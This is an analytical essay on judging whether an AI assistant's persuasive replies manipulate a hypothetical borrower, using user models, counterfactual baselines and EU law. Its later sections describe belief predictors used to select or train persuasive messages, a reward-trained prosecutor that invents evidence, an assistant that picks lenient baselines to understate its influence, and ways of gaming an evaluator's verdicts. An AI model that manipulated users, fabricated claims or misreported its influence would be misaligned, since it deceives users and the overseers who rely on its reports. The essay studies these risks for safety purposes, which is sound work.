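Models can disagree even when their designers make all the same choices. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained classifiers on medical images, 50 for each combination of dataset and design. Within each set, the classifiers differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Almost all of them were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, yet some patients' diagnoses would have depended on those random values. The share of images on which the classifiers in a set did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood cell classifiers to 50% for one set trained on breast ultrasounds, a dataset with only 546 training images.

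When a larger design was more accurate, its classifiers also agreed with each other more often, so a superhuman predictor might have less of this problem. But a classifier can learn from scans that come with correct diagnoses, and nobody can supply the correct answer for how confident Ana would have been without the message.

Disagreement between models also matters more in some cases than in others. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that predictions vary most near the boundary between two decisions, and that this disproportionately affects people from minority groups. If Ana had ended at 0.90 instead of 0.70, the same three baselines would have given shifts of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.22, and all three models would have flagged the reply.

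### What a good fit leaves open

An obvious response is to choose whichever model predicts people best. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict belief change in everyday conversations. In the study, 1,035 people talked to GPT-4o about questions such as whether to start investing. In some conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, such as promoting high-risk investments. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then predicted the second rating from the first rating and the conversation.

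The four models were about equally accurate, with typical errors of 20 to 22 points, but they erred in different directions. GPT-4o's predicted changes were 1.3 points too low on average, while those of Gemini 2.0 Flash were 2.1 points too high and those of Llama 3.1 were 2.8 points too high. These biases are small compared with the errors about individuals, which are larger than the 15 points our threshold would represent on this scale. People's actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the same average change for everybody would have done almost as well. Newer models may do better, but the study tested predictions of what people believed after a conversation they really had, which is easier than predicting what they would otherwise have believed.

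Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, studied the difference a message makes, using an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 climate interventions or none. They had three small language models simulate each participant and compared them with two ordinary regression models fitted to the human data. The language models' predictions of people's answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100 on average, and the regressions' by 23 to 24. But the language models' predictions of the interventions' average effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

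Equally accurate user models can give different verdicts because a message's estimated effect is the difference between two predictions, one with the message and one without it. A model that is 10 points too high for everyone in both cases gets the effect exactly right. A model that is 5 points too high with the message and 5 points too low without it predicts people's answers more accurately but overestimates the effect by 10 points.

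Li and Ji also tried choosing between prompts by how well the simulated answers matched those of people who saw no intervention. The prompt that fitted best, which gave the model examples from similar respondents, made the estimates of effects worse in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For environmental action, Claude 3 Haiku's error grew from 8.4 points to 44.2. An evaluator that chose Ana's user model by its fit to her record could therefore choose the one that is most wrong about the reply's effect.

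### Three simulated listeners and six persuaders

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built three simulated listeners that were almost equally accurate but gave different results for who was persuasive. They analysed 255 conversations using their framework, PersuasionTrace, which records what people believe after every message instead of only at the start and end. In the standard version, an American participant rated a claim from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 then argued for it if the rating was 50 or lower and against it otherwise. The participant rated the claim again after each of GPT-5's four messages.

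In 84 of the conversations, the claim was that social media is making people stupid. The participants in these conversations fell into two groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, 44 of them moved an average of 0.04 towards GPT-5's side. The other 40 moved 0.44, mostly early on, then drifted part of the way back.

One simulated listener is a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs linked by probabilities. For example, if a listener becomes more confident that short videos reduce attention spans, the network raises her credence that social media are making people stupid. It processes a message in three steps:

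1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. It scores how far each one supports the persuader's side and which beliefs it bears on.
2. The network turns each score into a multiplier on the odds of a belief. An argument that scores 0.9 for support has a strength of 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8. Its force depends on how relevant it is and how well its style suits the listener. If the force is 0.5, the multiplier is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, which raises a credence of 0.40 to 0.48.
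3. A language model writes the listener's reply, based on the updated beliefs.

The two rival listeners are language models that simulate the listener directly. Both are given the listener's starting belief. One also has a description of the belief network in its prompt but doesn't use the rule for updating beliefs.

To compare the simulators with particular people, Moore and colleagues also had the participants in the 84 conversations rate the related beliefs. Each simulator then went through three new conversations per participant, starting each time from that participant's initial beliefs. The replay error averages the errors in the final belief in the claim, the final related beliefs, and how much the related beliefs changed. For reference, the researchers compared held-out participants with others who had started from similar beliefs, which was possible for 76 of the 84. They then had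 six persuaders argue with each simulator about 27 claims. Five were recent language models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The sixth only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false, without giving arguments.

| Listener | Replay error | Rank of the persuader who only repeats the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Belief network | 0.1429 | 6th of 6 |
| Language model with a description of the network | 0.1450 | 1st of 6 |
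| Language model alone | 0.1454 | 2nd of 6 |
| Held-out humans | 0.1507 | not tested |

The best and worst simulators differ in replay error by 0.0025, or a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Moore and colleagues treat the result as "a pilot signal", not proof that one simulator is better, because the gaps are small and the human comparison group is limited. The replays also covered only one claim. All three simulators did better than the human comparison group, but this may be easier than it sounds, since a simulator can reduce its error by staying close to the average, while another person's answers reflect their own quirks.

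The ranks differ far more than the replay errors do. On one question about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the plain language model's belief by 0.003, while repetition alone moved it by 0.89. Moore and colleagues assume that restating a claim is not persuasion, which would make the belief network the most realistic of the three. That is plausible, but they did not test the repeating persuader on people. They also had a language model rate how human each listener seemed. The belief network scored 81 out of 100, real participants 80, and the other two models about 64 each, though a language model's ratings are weak evidence too.

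To compute a baseline for Ana, a user model has to predict how she would respond to something other than the reply she got. The three simulators reproduced conversations like those on record almost equally well, but their predictions differed for kinds of messages that the record didn't contain.

### When the models agree

Agreement between user models is less reassuring than it would be if they made mistakes independently, because language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came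 from different companies. If that trend continues, future predictors will make fewer errors, but comparing them will reveal a smaller share of the errors that remain.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found something similar in forecasts of real events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and all three tended to overestimate the likelihood of events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation would exist even between perfect forecasters, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Models of Ana could err together for the same reason if none of them foresaw her friend's phone call.

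We can work out how much this reduces the benefit of consulting several models. If three models' errors are equally large, average out to zero and have a correlation of r with each other, the typical error of their average is

√((1 + 2r)/3) × the typical error of one model

If the models' errors are independent (r = 0), averaging cuts the error by 42%. If r is 0.77, averaging cuts it by only 8%. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the models share. For instance, all six models that Pohl and colleagues tested predicted smaller but more frequent changes of belief than people showed. A panel of those six could unanimously clear a message that had a large effect on a few people.

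Relying on a single model is even riskier if someone uses it to select messages. Suppose a company drafts ten replies to Ana, each of which would really shift her credence by 0.25, and sends one that its user model scores below 0.15. The model might be right about eight of them, 0.11 too high for another and 0.11 too low for the last. Its errors average out to zero, but the company will send the reply scored at 0.14. Selection therefore favours replies whose effects the model underestimates, even if nobody is deliberately searching for persuasive messages. Moore and colleagues warn that when designers optimise against a simulator that doesn't behave like people, it can systematically favour the wrong strategies. In their study, a designer who used either of the language models as the listener would have concluded that repetition works better than most frontier models' arguments.

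A second user model would probably catch the bad reply if its errors were independent of the first model's. If both were trained on the same data, the second might well give the same 0.14.

### Reaching a verdict on Ana

Before combining the three models, the evaluator can try to eliminate some of them. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* describes a way to find groups of people on whom two models disagree substantially and bring the predictions for those groups closer together. For Ana, the evaluator could look for other borrowers for whom the models also predict baselines of about 0.45, 0.58 and 0.68, and withhold the assistant's reply from a random half. If that half's average credence was 0.46 the next morning, the models that predicted 0.58 and 0.68 would be wrong about the group. But an experiment can only set bounds on individual effects, so Ana could still be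 a borrower who would have reached 0.68.

If all three models survive, the evaluator needs a rule for combining them. Each of the following rules gives a different kind of answer:

| Rule | Result for the reply to Ana |
|---|---|
| Average the models | Shift of 0.13, so no flag |
| Flag if any plausible model flags | Flag |
| Report an interval | Shift between 0.02 and 0.25 |
| Abstain unless all models agree | No verdict |

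The average baseline is 0.57, which gives a shift just under the threshold. If the model that gave 0.45 is right, the evaluator has missed a shift of 0.25. The result also depends on which models are included. Adding a fourth with a baseline of 0.47 would lower the average to 0.545, and the reply would fail with a shift of 0.155, even though nobody had learned anything new about Ana. A majority vote, another common method according to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), clears the reply by two to one. But it also depends on which models are included, so a company could change the outcome by adding several near-copies of a lenient model.

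Flagging the reply if any model flags it protects Ana best, but it also raises more false alarms. If each of the three models wrongly flags 10% of honest replies and their errors are independent, this rule will wrongly flag 27% of them, and every added model raises that figure. Even the neutral summary, which would have brought Ana to 0.60, is exactly at the threshold under the first model, so a fourth model with a baseline of 0.44 would flag it. An assistant under this rule would learn to say very little. Someone would also have to decide which models are plausible enough to include.

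Reporting an interval is more candid, and it may be all a researcher needs. But the interval doesn't settle whether a regulator should act or an assistant should send the reply. Readers may also mistake it for a guarantee that the true shift is between 0.02 and 0.25, when it is only the range of three models' estimates. If Ana would have stayed at 0.40, the true shift is 0.30, which is outside the interval.

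An evaluator can avoid arbitrary verdicts by abstaining when its models disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend this for medical scans, with an expert taking over whenever the classifiers disagree. In their experiments, groups of up to ten classifiers gave a diagnosis only when they were unanimous. The groups were generally more accurate on the scans they diagnosed, but they left the others undecided, and some of their unanimous diagnoses of chest X-rays were still wrong. Abstention is less useful in Ana's case. A doctor can examine the patient or order another test, but a human reviewer can't observe what Ana would have believed without the message any more than the models can. The assistant must also either send the reply or not, so if the evaluator abstains, some other rule has to decide. And if models disagree most about people from minority groups, those people will get the least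 protection.

The best rule depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the evaluator gives each model a probability of one third, the chance that the reply shifted Ana by more than 0.15 is one third. Flagging is then worthwhile if missing a manipulative reply is more than twice as bad as flagging an honest one, which could be true for advice about a mortgage but probably isn't for a film suggestion. The equal probabilities are a further assumption, though, since the record doesn't provide evidence for any one model over the others.

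### Judging by an average listener

The evaluator could also ask how the reply would affect a reference listener who stands in for everyone, instead of trying to compute what Ana herself would otherwise have believed. EU consumer law has long done something similar. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 judges a sales practice by its effect on the average consumer, whom its preamble describes as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If a practice targets a particular group, the standard is the average member of that group. The directive also protects people who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, if the trader could have foreseen the effect on them.

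The directive also contains a counterfactual. As Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, it says that a practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs a consumer's ability to make an informed decision and thereby causes a decision "that he would not have taken otherwise". The 2022 draft of the AI Act that they analysed also spoke of materially distorting behaviour but didn't include this explanation. The final wording of Article 5(1)(a) includes it, referring to a decision that people "would not have otherwise taken".

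Bermúdez and colleagues emphasise that distorting someone's behaviour means more than changing it. Even a perfect prediction of what Ana would otherwise have done would establish only half the case, because someone would still have to show that the assistant impaired her ability to decide.

The legal test depends on decisions rather than credences, so it can also reverse the verdict that most of the models support. Suppose Ana switches mortgage if her credence is above 0.65. Her credence after the reply is 0.70, so she switches. Two of the three models estimate that her credence without the message would have been 0.45 or 0.58, too low for her to switch, while the third estimates 0.68, which is high enough. Two models therefore imply that the reply made the difference, although only one did when the test was a shift of more than 0.15.

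The evaluator's task is much easier if the standard is an average listener. A randomised experiment can measure a reply's average effect on borrowers, which would settle the three models' disagreement about the group. A company could run the experiment before releasing its assistant and would then know what standard it had to meet.

An average can hide serious effects on a few people, though, so a message that strongly influences only them could pass.

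Someone also has to choose the group, because Ana belongs to several and the average effect may differ between them. She is a borrower, a first-time switcher, a person with an enthusiastic brother and a customer of a particular bank. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* relates it to the disagreement between equally accurate models. The three models of Ana may in effect be comparing her with three different groups.

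The legal standard also differs somewhat from an experimental average, because the directive's preamble states that the average consumer test is not a statistical one and leaves courts to judge the typical reaction. Real borrowers may be less careful than the law assumes. If a reply shifted them by 0.25 on average but would have shifted a reasonably circumspect borrower by only 0.10, a court could reach the opposite verdict from one based on the experimental average.

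Some user models may already be closer to a reference listener than their designers intended. Di Cursi and colleagues found that many of the models they tested gave answers close to a typical person's, or to the model's own defaults, whichever individual they were simulating. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, the digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study gave less varied answers than the real participants on 154 of 164 outcomes. An evaluator built on such models would appear to judge the effect on Ana while mostly judging the effect on an average borrower. An explicit reference listener would be more transparent, and more accurate if it were based on experiments.

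### Messages written for one person

A reference listener works best when many people see the same message, such as a television advertisement, but an assistant writes each reply for one user. Suppose the reply to Ana mentions that her brother was right about his mortgage and reminds her how anxious she was about money last winter. It might shift her credence by 0.25 but have no effect on a random borrower, who doesn't share that history. If the evaluator tests the reply on average borrowers, it will pass because the details that persuade Ana are specific to her.

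Much simpler tailoring already has this problem. Bermúdez and colleagues describe a study that matched Facebook advertisements for make-up to people's predicted personalities. Extroverts saw a slogan about dancing as if no one was watching, and introverts saw one about beauty not having to shout. Matched advertisements led to 50% more purchases than unmatched ones, although other researchers have questioned the study's methods. Testing either slogan on a mixed audience would have underestimated its effect on the people it was meant for.

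The evaluator could narrow the reference group to people who resemble Ana in everything the reply relies on. But as the group shrinks, there are fewer people to experiment on, and eventually only Ana is left. The evaluator then has to use a user model again and choose between 0.45, 0.58 and 0.68. The exception in the Commission's guidelines for highly personalised manipulation leads to the same difficulty.

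A better option is to test the assistant instead of the individual reply. Researchers could randomly assign borrowers to the assistant's personalised replies or to a neutral summary, then compare what the two groups believe. Each borrower in the first group would read a different text, but the average difference between the groups would still measure the effect of personalisation. If it was 0.10, a regulator could hold the company accountable for that figure without a user model. The experiment wouldn't establish whether the assistant manipulated Ana, and an assistant that treats most borrowers fairly but exploits a few could still get a good result. Reporting results separately for groups that might be easy to exploit, such as people in debt, would help if researchers know which groups to look at and have enough people in each.

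## Whether an evaluator that predicts beliefs can also manipulate them

An evaluator that judges replies written for Ana needs a model of how she responds to messages, and a manipulator would want the same model. If the model can forecast her credence after any message, the evaluator can use it to check a reply against the threshold. Someone who wants her to switch mortgages could have the assistant draft a hundred replies, use the model to forecast her credence after each, and send the one with the highest forecast.

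Having the forecasts doesn't commit anyone to using them to manipulate people. Pharmacists, for example, normally use their knowledge of dangerous doses to prevent poisonings. A company with a forecast of Ana's shift could publish it, block replies that exceed the threshold, or reward its assistant for keeping the shift small. It could also reward the assistant for making the shift large, and only that use makes changing her mind the goal. But switching between these uses may take very little work, so the worry extends to whoever controls the evaluator later, including a new owner or a thief.

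### How much selection gains

The size of the danger depends on how accurate the predictor is. Suppose the drafts' true effects on Ana have a standard deviation of s, and the predicted effects have a correlation of r with the true ones. Sending the draft with the highest prediction out of N, instead of a random draft, gains on average

r × s × (expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution)

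The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is 2.51 on average, so the winning draft's prediction will typically be 2.51 standard deviations above the average prediction. Its true effect will also be above average, but only by 2.51 × r × s, because some of its high score is error.

Let s be 3 points on a 100-point belief scale. The table compares what a manipulator gains from the best of 100 drafts with what an evaluator gets from the same predictor. The evaluator wants to catch the 10% of messages with the largest true effects, so it flags the 10% with the largest predicted effects.

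| Correlation r | Flagged messages that really are in the top tenth | Manipulator's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 points |
| 0.2 | 17% | 1.5 points |
| 0.5 | 32% | 3.8 points |
| 0.8 | 56% | 6.0 points |

Both columns rise together because a predictor that can detect most of the strongest messages can also find them for a manipulator.

The formula assumes that the drafts are independent and that predictions and true effects are jointly normal. Real drafts by one assistant tend to resemble each other, which makes s smaller. The predictor may also be least reliable for the unusual drafts that get extreme scores. r must be the correlation across messages for one listener, which few studies measure. Pohl and colleagues came close to measuring it with their rankings of Reddit comments. The correlations were about zero, so using those models to choose comments would have gained little or nothing.

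A manipulator also needs to know less than an evaluator does. Ana's no-message credence is 0.45 whichever draft the assistant sends, so the draft that raises her credence most is the one that leaves it highest, and the manipulator can find it without computing the counterfactual belief. If a predictor's forecasts of her credence after each draft are all 0.20 too high, it will misjudge which shifts exceed the threshold but still rank the drafts correctly. A manipulator can also learn from results by asking listeners what they believe after a message. The difficulty of confirming counterfactual beliefs therefore hinders an evaluator much more than a manipulator.

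### A selector tested on people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built a selector of this kind and tested it on people in Britain. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* is their study of 77,000 people, in which some chatbots were much more persuasive than a static message. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's belief would change, given the conversation so far. At every turn, a chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the participant saw the one that the model predicted would change their belief the most.

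With two open Llama models, selection added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3 points, an increase of about a third. Selection made the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average gain of only 0.63 points on top of 9.8. They suggest that these models' drafts were more alike, which corresponds to a smaller s in the formula.

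If each conversation had involved a single choice among 12 drafts, a gain of 2.32 points would imply that r × s was about 1.4, which is consistent with an r of 0.47 and an s of 3 points. This estimate is rough because the selector chose again at every turn. Hackenburg and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because the selector compared only replies written under the same instructions and could not, for example, choose between a story and a list of facts.

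The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added only 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from chance. In this study at least, predicting which reply would work helped more than imitating earlier successes.

Selection reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points in the Llama models, although nobody had set the selector to prefer inaccurate replies. The selector also favoured replies with more factual claims, which were generally more persuasive.

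### Turning a deception score around

Training can go further than selection because it changes what the assistant writes in the first place. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, used a modelled listener to make an AI system less deceptive. Their score, belief misalignment, compares the listener's beliefs with the truth before and after a conversation:

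score = (final distance from the truth − initial distance from the truth) / number of messages

The distance is the sum of the gaps between the listener's credence in each relevant claim and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Suppose two claims matter to Ana: that the new mortgage has a lower rate, which is true, and that leaving her present mortgage is free, which is false. She starts at 0.5 on both, so her distance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. After two messages she is at 0.6 and 0.9, so her distance is 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. It has grown by 0.3, and the score is 0.3/2 = 0.15. A positive score means the conversation left her further from the truth.

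Honest statements can offset a deception in the score. If the same messages had also raised her credence in the lower rate to 0.9, her final distance would be 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 and the score would be zero, even though she would still be badly wrong about the exit fee.

This score had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of deceptiveness in 60 conversations. A second score, which measured only how far each message moved the listener, whether towards the truth or away from it, had a correlation of 0.74. The second score is close to the earlier-belief baseline, so taking the truth into account improved agreement with the human ratings only slightly.

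Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a Llama model to play a seller who wants a buyer to view a house. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, and rewarded low belief misalignment. The trained seller's misalignment score was 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than the 0.49 scored by a standard Llama tuned to follow instructions. The model they started from scored 0.42. The trained seller's success at the task also fell, from 0.52 to 0.40. The researchers had rescaled the misalignment score to run from 0 to 1, so the percentage depends partly on where they put zero. Language models played the buyer and estimated the buyer's beliefs, so the result doesn't establish how much less the seller would mislead a person.

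Someone could train a deceptive seller with the same setup just by rewarding a high score instead of a low one. Abdulhai and colleagues did not try this, but *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when training rewards a model for changing a listener's belief without restricting how it does so. The model played the prosecutor in criminal trials from the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. Another language model played a juror and reported the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor was supposed to use only the evidence on record, so the researchers could identify anything it made up.

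When a juror started at a probability of 0.10, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised it by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 afterwards, out of a possible 0.90. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, although nobody had told the model to invent evidence. Fabrication also increased when Wei and colleagues tested the trained models on Abdulhai's house-selling task and a similar one about nutrition advice.

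How much of this would work on people is uncertain. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. The prosecutor may partly have learned to exploit a gullible simulated juror. However, the persuaders in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained against a Llama listener and were also more persuasive with Mistral and Qwen listeners. This is weak evidence about people, because language models make many of the same mistakes.

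Researchers already use modelled beliefs to train persuasive systems. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a persuader whose reward depends on both the outcome of the conversation and beliefs elicited from a simulated listener. Moore and colleagues present their belief network partly as a basis for "safer optimization of persuasive systems", but whether such optimisation is safe would depend largely on what the designer rewards.

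### Persuasion without a model of Ana

One reply to the dual-use argument is that manipulators don't need a model of the individual, because generic persuasion already works well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, all the AI systems that argued about policy used the same strategy of providing a lot of information. They moved participants about 13 points further than an unrelated chat, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had researched the topics in advance.

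The AI systems' advantage seems to have come largely from how much they said. They made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length, sent at human speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. A manipulator could make many claims without knowing anything about Ana in advance, although a chatbot that answers her objections does adapt to her during the conversation.

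Evidence on personalisation is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested three methods: describing the participant in the chatbot's instructions, training chatbots on personalised conversations, and giving the selector the participant's initial attitude, reasons and background. Together, these methods added 0.43 points to an average effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. But *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had basic information about its opponent.

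In their own experiment, twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that sometimes secretly received measures of their heart rate and pupil size. In conversations where the chatbot had these data, attitudes moved 0.57 points further towards its position on a seven-point scale. However, in those conversations it was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and it asked fewer questions, so the instructions or the change of style may explain part of the difference. With so few participants, the true effect could also be much smaller or larger.

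Personal records can help to choose messages even when they predict individual ratings imperfectly. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) gave language models seven of each smoker's ratings of messages about quitting, then had them predict three more. The best of these "digital twins" predicted 45–49% of ratings exactly on a five-point scale, compared with at most 39% for models without the person's earlier ratings. People rated the messages selected by the twins higher than random messages, and within half a point of the best possible selection. The ratings measure how helpful a message seemed, which may differ from how much it changes anyone's beliefs or behaviour. The study's messages were meant to help smokers quit, but a tobacco company could use the same method to choose advertisements.

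We can split a message's effect on Ana into a part common to all borrowers and a part specific to her. Suppose the common part has a standard deviation of 2 points across drafts and the specific part 2.24 points. Together they give the standard deviation of 3 points used above, since 2² + 2.24² is about 3². A manipulator choosing the best of 100 drafts would gain 2 × 2.51 = 5.0 points with a perfect predictor of borrowers in general, and 7.5 points with a perfect predictor of Ana. With these numbers, modeling Ana individually raises the manipulator's gain by half.

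Hackenburg's results suggest that tailoring to the individual has contributed less to persuasion than generic methods, at least with a short questionnaire and one conversation about politics. An evaluator with years of Ana's messages might find more to exploit. The success of generic persuasion weakens the claim that evaluators create a new danger, but this objection becomes less convincing as user models improve.

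### Predicting only the baseline

An evaluator can also avoid forecasting Ana's response to each draft by judging the reply after she has read it. It can then ask for her credence, which is 0.70, and has to predict only what she would have believed without the reply. That prediction is 0.45 for all 100 drafts, so nobody can use it to choose between them.

The evaluator could still help someone choose whom to approach. If borrowers switch when their credence exceeds 0.65, a lender could use it to find those at 0.60, who need only a small push. This use is less worrying, though not harmless, compared with choosing the most effective message.

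The baseline determines how much a predictor must model Ana's responses. Using her earlier belief requires no forecast of her responses, and the no-message baseline requires only forecasts of how she would respond to the sources she would have consulted. The neutral-summary baseline requires a forecast of her response to the summary, and a predictor that can make this forecast may also be able to predict her response to any text substituted for it. The full-information baseline requires such forecasts for a long series of facts. The baselines that allow for good teaching therefore also require the most dangerous predictors.

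An evaluator that checks replies only after they are sent can't stop one from reaching Ana either. To screen replies in advance, it has to forecast how she would respond to each one.

### When the speaker is already superhuman

Another reply is that a sufficiently capable assistant could model Ana without the evaluator's help. If it already predicts her responses as well as the evaluator does, access to the evaluator would not make it better at persuading her. It might even be reckless to leave the evaluator weaker than the assistant it is supposed to check.

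This is a good reason to build evaluators if superhuman persuaders are coming anyway. But we assumed only that the predictor is superhuman, and the speaker may not be. The small Llama model became much more persuasive when it used a better model's predictions. A leaked evaluator could do the same for people who can't afford the best assistants.

An ability to predict Ana is also easier to misuse when the prediction is a number. An assistant may have learned a great deal about people without being rewarded in training for influencing them. But an evaluator outputs a score that a company can use directly in training, as Wei, Desai and colleagues did with the juror's reported belief.

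More persuasive messages also don't necessarily have more influence over people's lives. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument moved political attitudes by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point. The AI's persuasive effect in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. But a brief effect may be enough for a manipulator who needs Ana to sign a contract tonight.

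### An evaluator that judges its own messages

If the assistant that writes to Ana also evaluates the reply, it can mislead without making a claim that anyone could disprove, because nobody can observe what she would otherwise have believed. It could choose, from the three equally accurate user models, the one with a baseline of 0.68 and report that it moved her belief by only 0.02.

The same selection problem arises when the assistant can choose among baselines instead of messages. Suppose ten plausible models give independent estimates of Ana's shift, normally distributed around 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of the ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, or about 0.10, so a reply judged by that estimate would typically pass a threshold of 0.15. Training that rewards the assistant for passing would favour baselines that give low estimates, even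 if the assistant doesn't intend this.

Withholding replies from a random group of borrowers can expose an assistant that always chooses the highest baseline. But an assistant could report the right average and still conceal what it did to individuals. If credences rose by 0.25 on average, it could report a rise of 0.25 for every borrower, and the experiment might not reveal that some rose by far more and others fell.

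Training for persuasion may also make a model worse at judging whether what it has said is true. Wei, Desai and colleagues collected claims that their prosecutors had invented and asked the models whether each one was true of the case. The longer a model had trained, the more often it accepted the same invented claims as true. Models also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than outside it. Some of the fabrication therefore seems to have been error rather than lying. An assistant could likewise give Ana a false account of its influence without recognising it as false.

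One remedy is to make the evaluator commit to a baseline and a user model before it sees the reply, so that nobody can choose a model because it excuses the reply. But this also prevents the evaluator from taking the first of Pearl's three steps, which here means using Ana's response as evidence about her trust and her starting point, so the verdict would use less of what is known about her.

### What safeguards remove and what they cost

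A separate evaluator, run by a regulator or an independent company, is the obvious protection against self-serving baselines. It doesn't remove the dual-use problem, because the predictor still exists and a second organisation now holds Ana's records. A different owner is also not enough to make the evaluator independent, because if both systems come from the same underlying model, the evaluator may miss the same things as the assistant.

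The separate evaluator also needs some power over the assistant. Wei, Desai and colleagues trained their prosecutors to recognise fabricated claims almost perfectly, but this had little effect on how often they used misleading or coercive tactics. Penalising each such tactic during training cut the number by more than half, but persuasiveness then grew by only about a quarter, compared with 76% in the smaller model without penalties. The same language model played the juror, assigned the penalties and counted the tactics afterwards, so some of the measured fall may be tactics that it failed to notice.

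Operators could also give the assistant less information, by reporting only pass or fail, or by limiting how many drafts it can submit. The table shows what a manipulator would gain on average if r is 0.8, s is 3 points and the evaluator flags the 10% of drafts with the highest predicted effects. In the middle column, the evaluator blocks every flagged draft. In the last column, the manipulator can send the chosen draft by another route, such as email.

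| What the manipulator learns | Flagged drafts blocked | Another route available |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for 100 drafts | 2.9 points | 6.0 points |
| Scores for 10 drafts | 2.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Only pass or fail | −0.5 points | 4.2 points |

Pass-or-fail verdicts work very well when every message has to go through the evaluator, because the evaluator blocks the strongest drafts and the manipulator can't tell which of the rest is strongest. But if the manipulator can also send messages without going through the evaluator, it can use the flags to find strong drafts. It can keep drafting until the evaluator flags something, which takes ten attempts on average, and then send that draft.

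Reducing the number of drafts from 100 to 10 removes less than half of the gain, because most of the benefit of selection comes from the first few comparisons. A limit on drafts would have to be very strict to make much difference, and it would also hinder an honest assistant that wants to compare several replies and send the one with the least undue influence. With pass-or-fail verdicts, users and regulators can't tell whether a blocked reply would have shifted Ana's belief by 0.16 or by 0.60.

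Limits on each user don't prevent a company from pooling the answers. Hackenburg's selector needed 56,283 conversations, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so even one verdict per conversation could soon provide enough data to train an imitation of the evaluator. As a related precaution, the UK government's AI Security Institute released only 24 example conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could help someone train a persuasive model. As a result, outside researchers can't check most of the conversations.

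A group-level model, which predicts borrowers in general but uses no information specific to Ana, would protect her privacy and rule out the most personal forms of targeting. In the example with general and individual differences, it would reduce a perfect predictor's gain from 7.5 points to 5.0. But it would also miss messages that work only on her, so group-level evaluators are weakest against tailored manipulation. Where tailoring adds little, a manipulator could still get most of the benefit of an individual model from a group-level one.

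The most cautious option is to avoid modelling people at all. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a case for this for advanced AI in general in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine asking an AI system to design a city's transport network. If the system contains no model of people, its users' approval of the design is some evidence that the design is good. If it does model people, it may have produced a design that is good at winning their approval, so their approval is weaker evidence.

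An evaluator that models regulators well enough could also tailor its reports to reassure them. Limiting what the evaluator knows about people would not work for an effect-based test, because the evaluator has to predict what a listener believes. The limit would also be hard to apply to chatbots, which learn a good deal about people from human writing.

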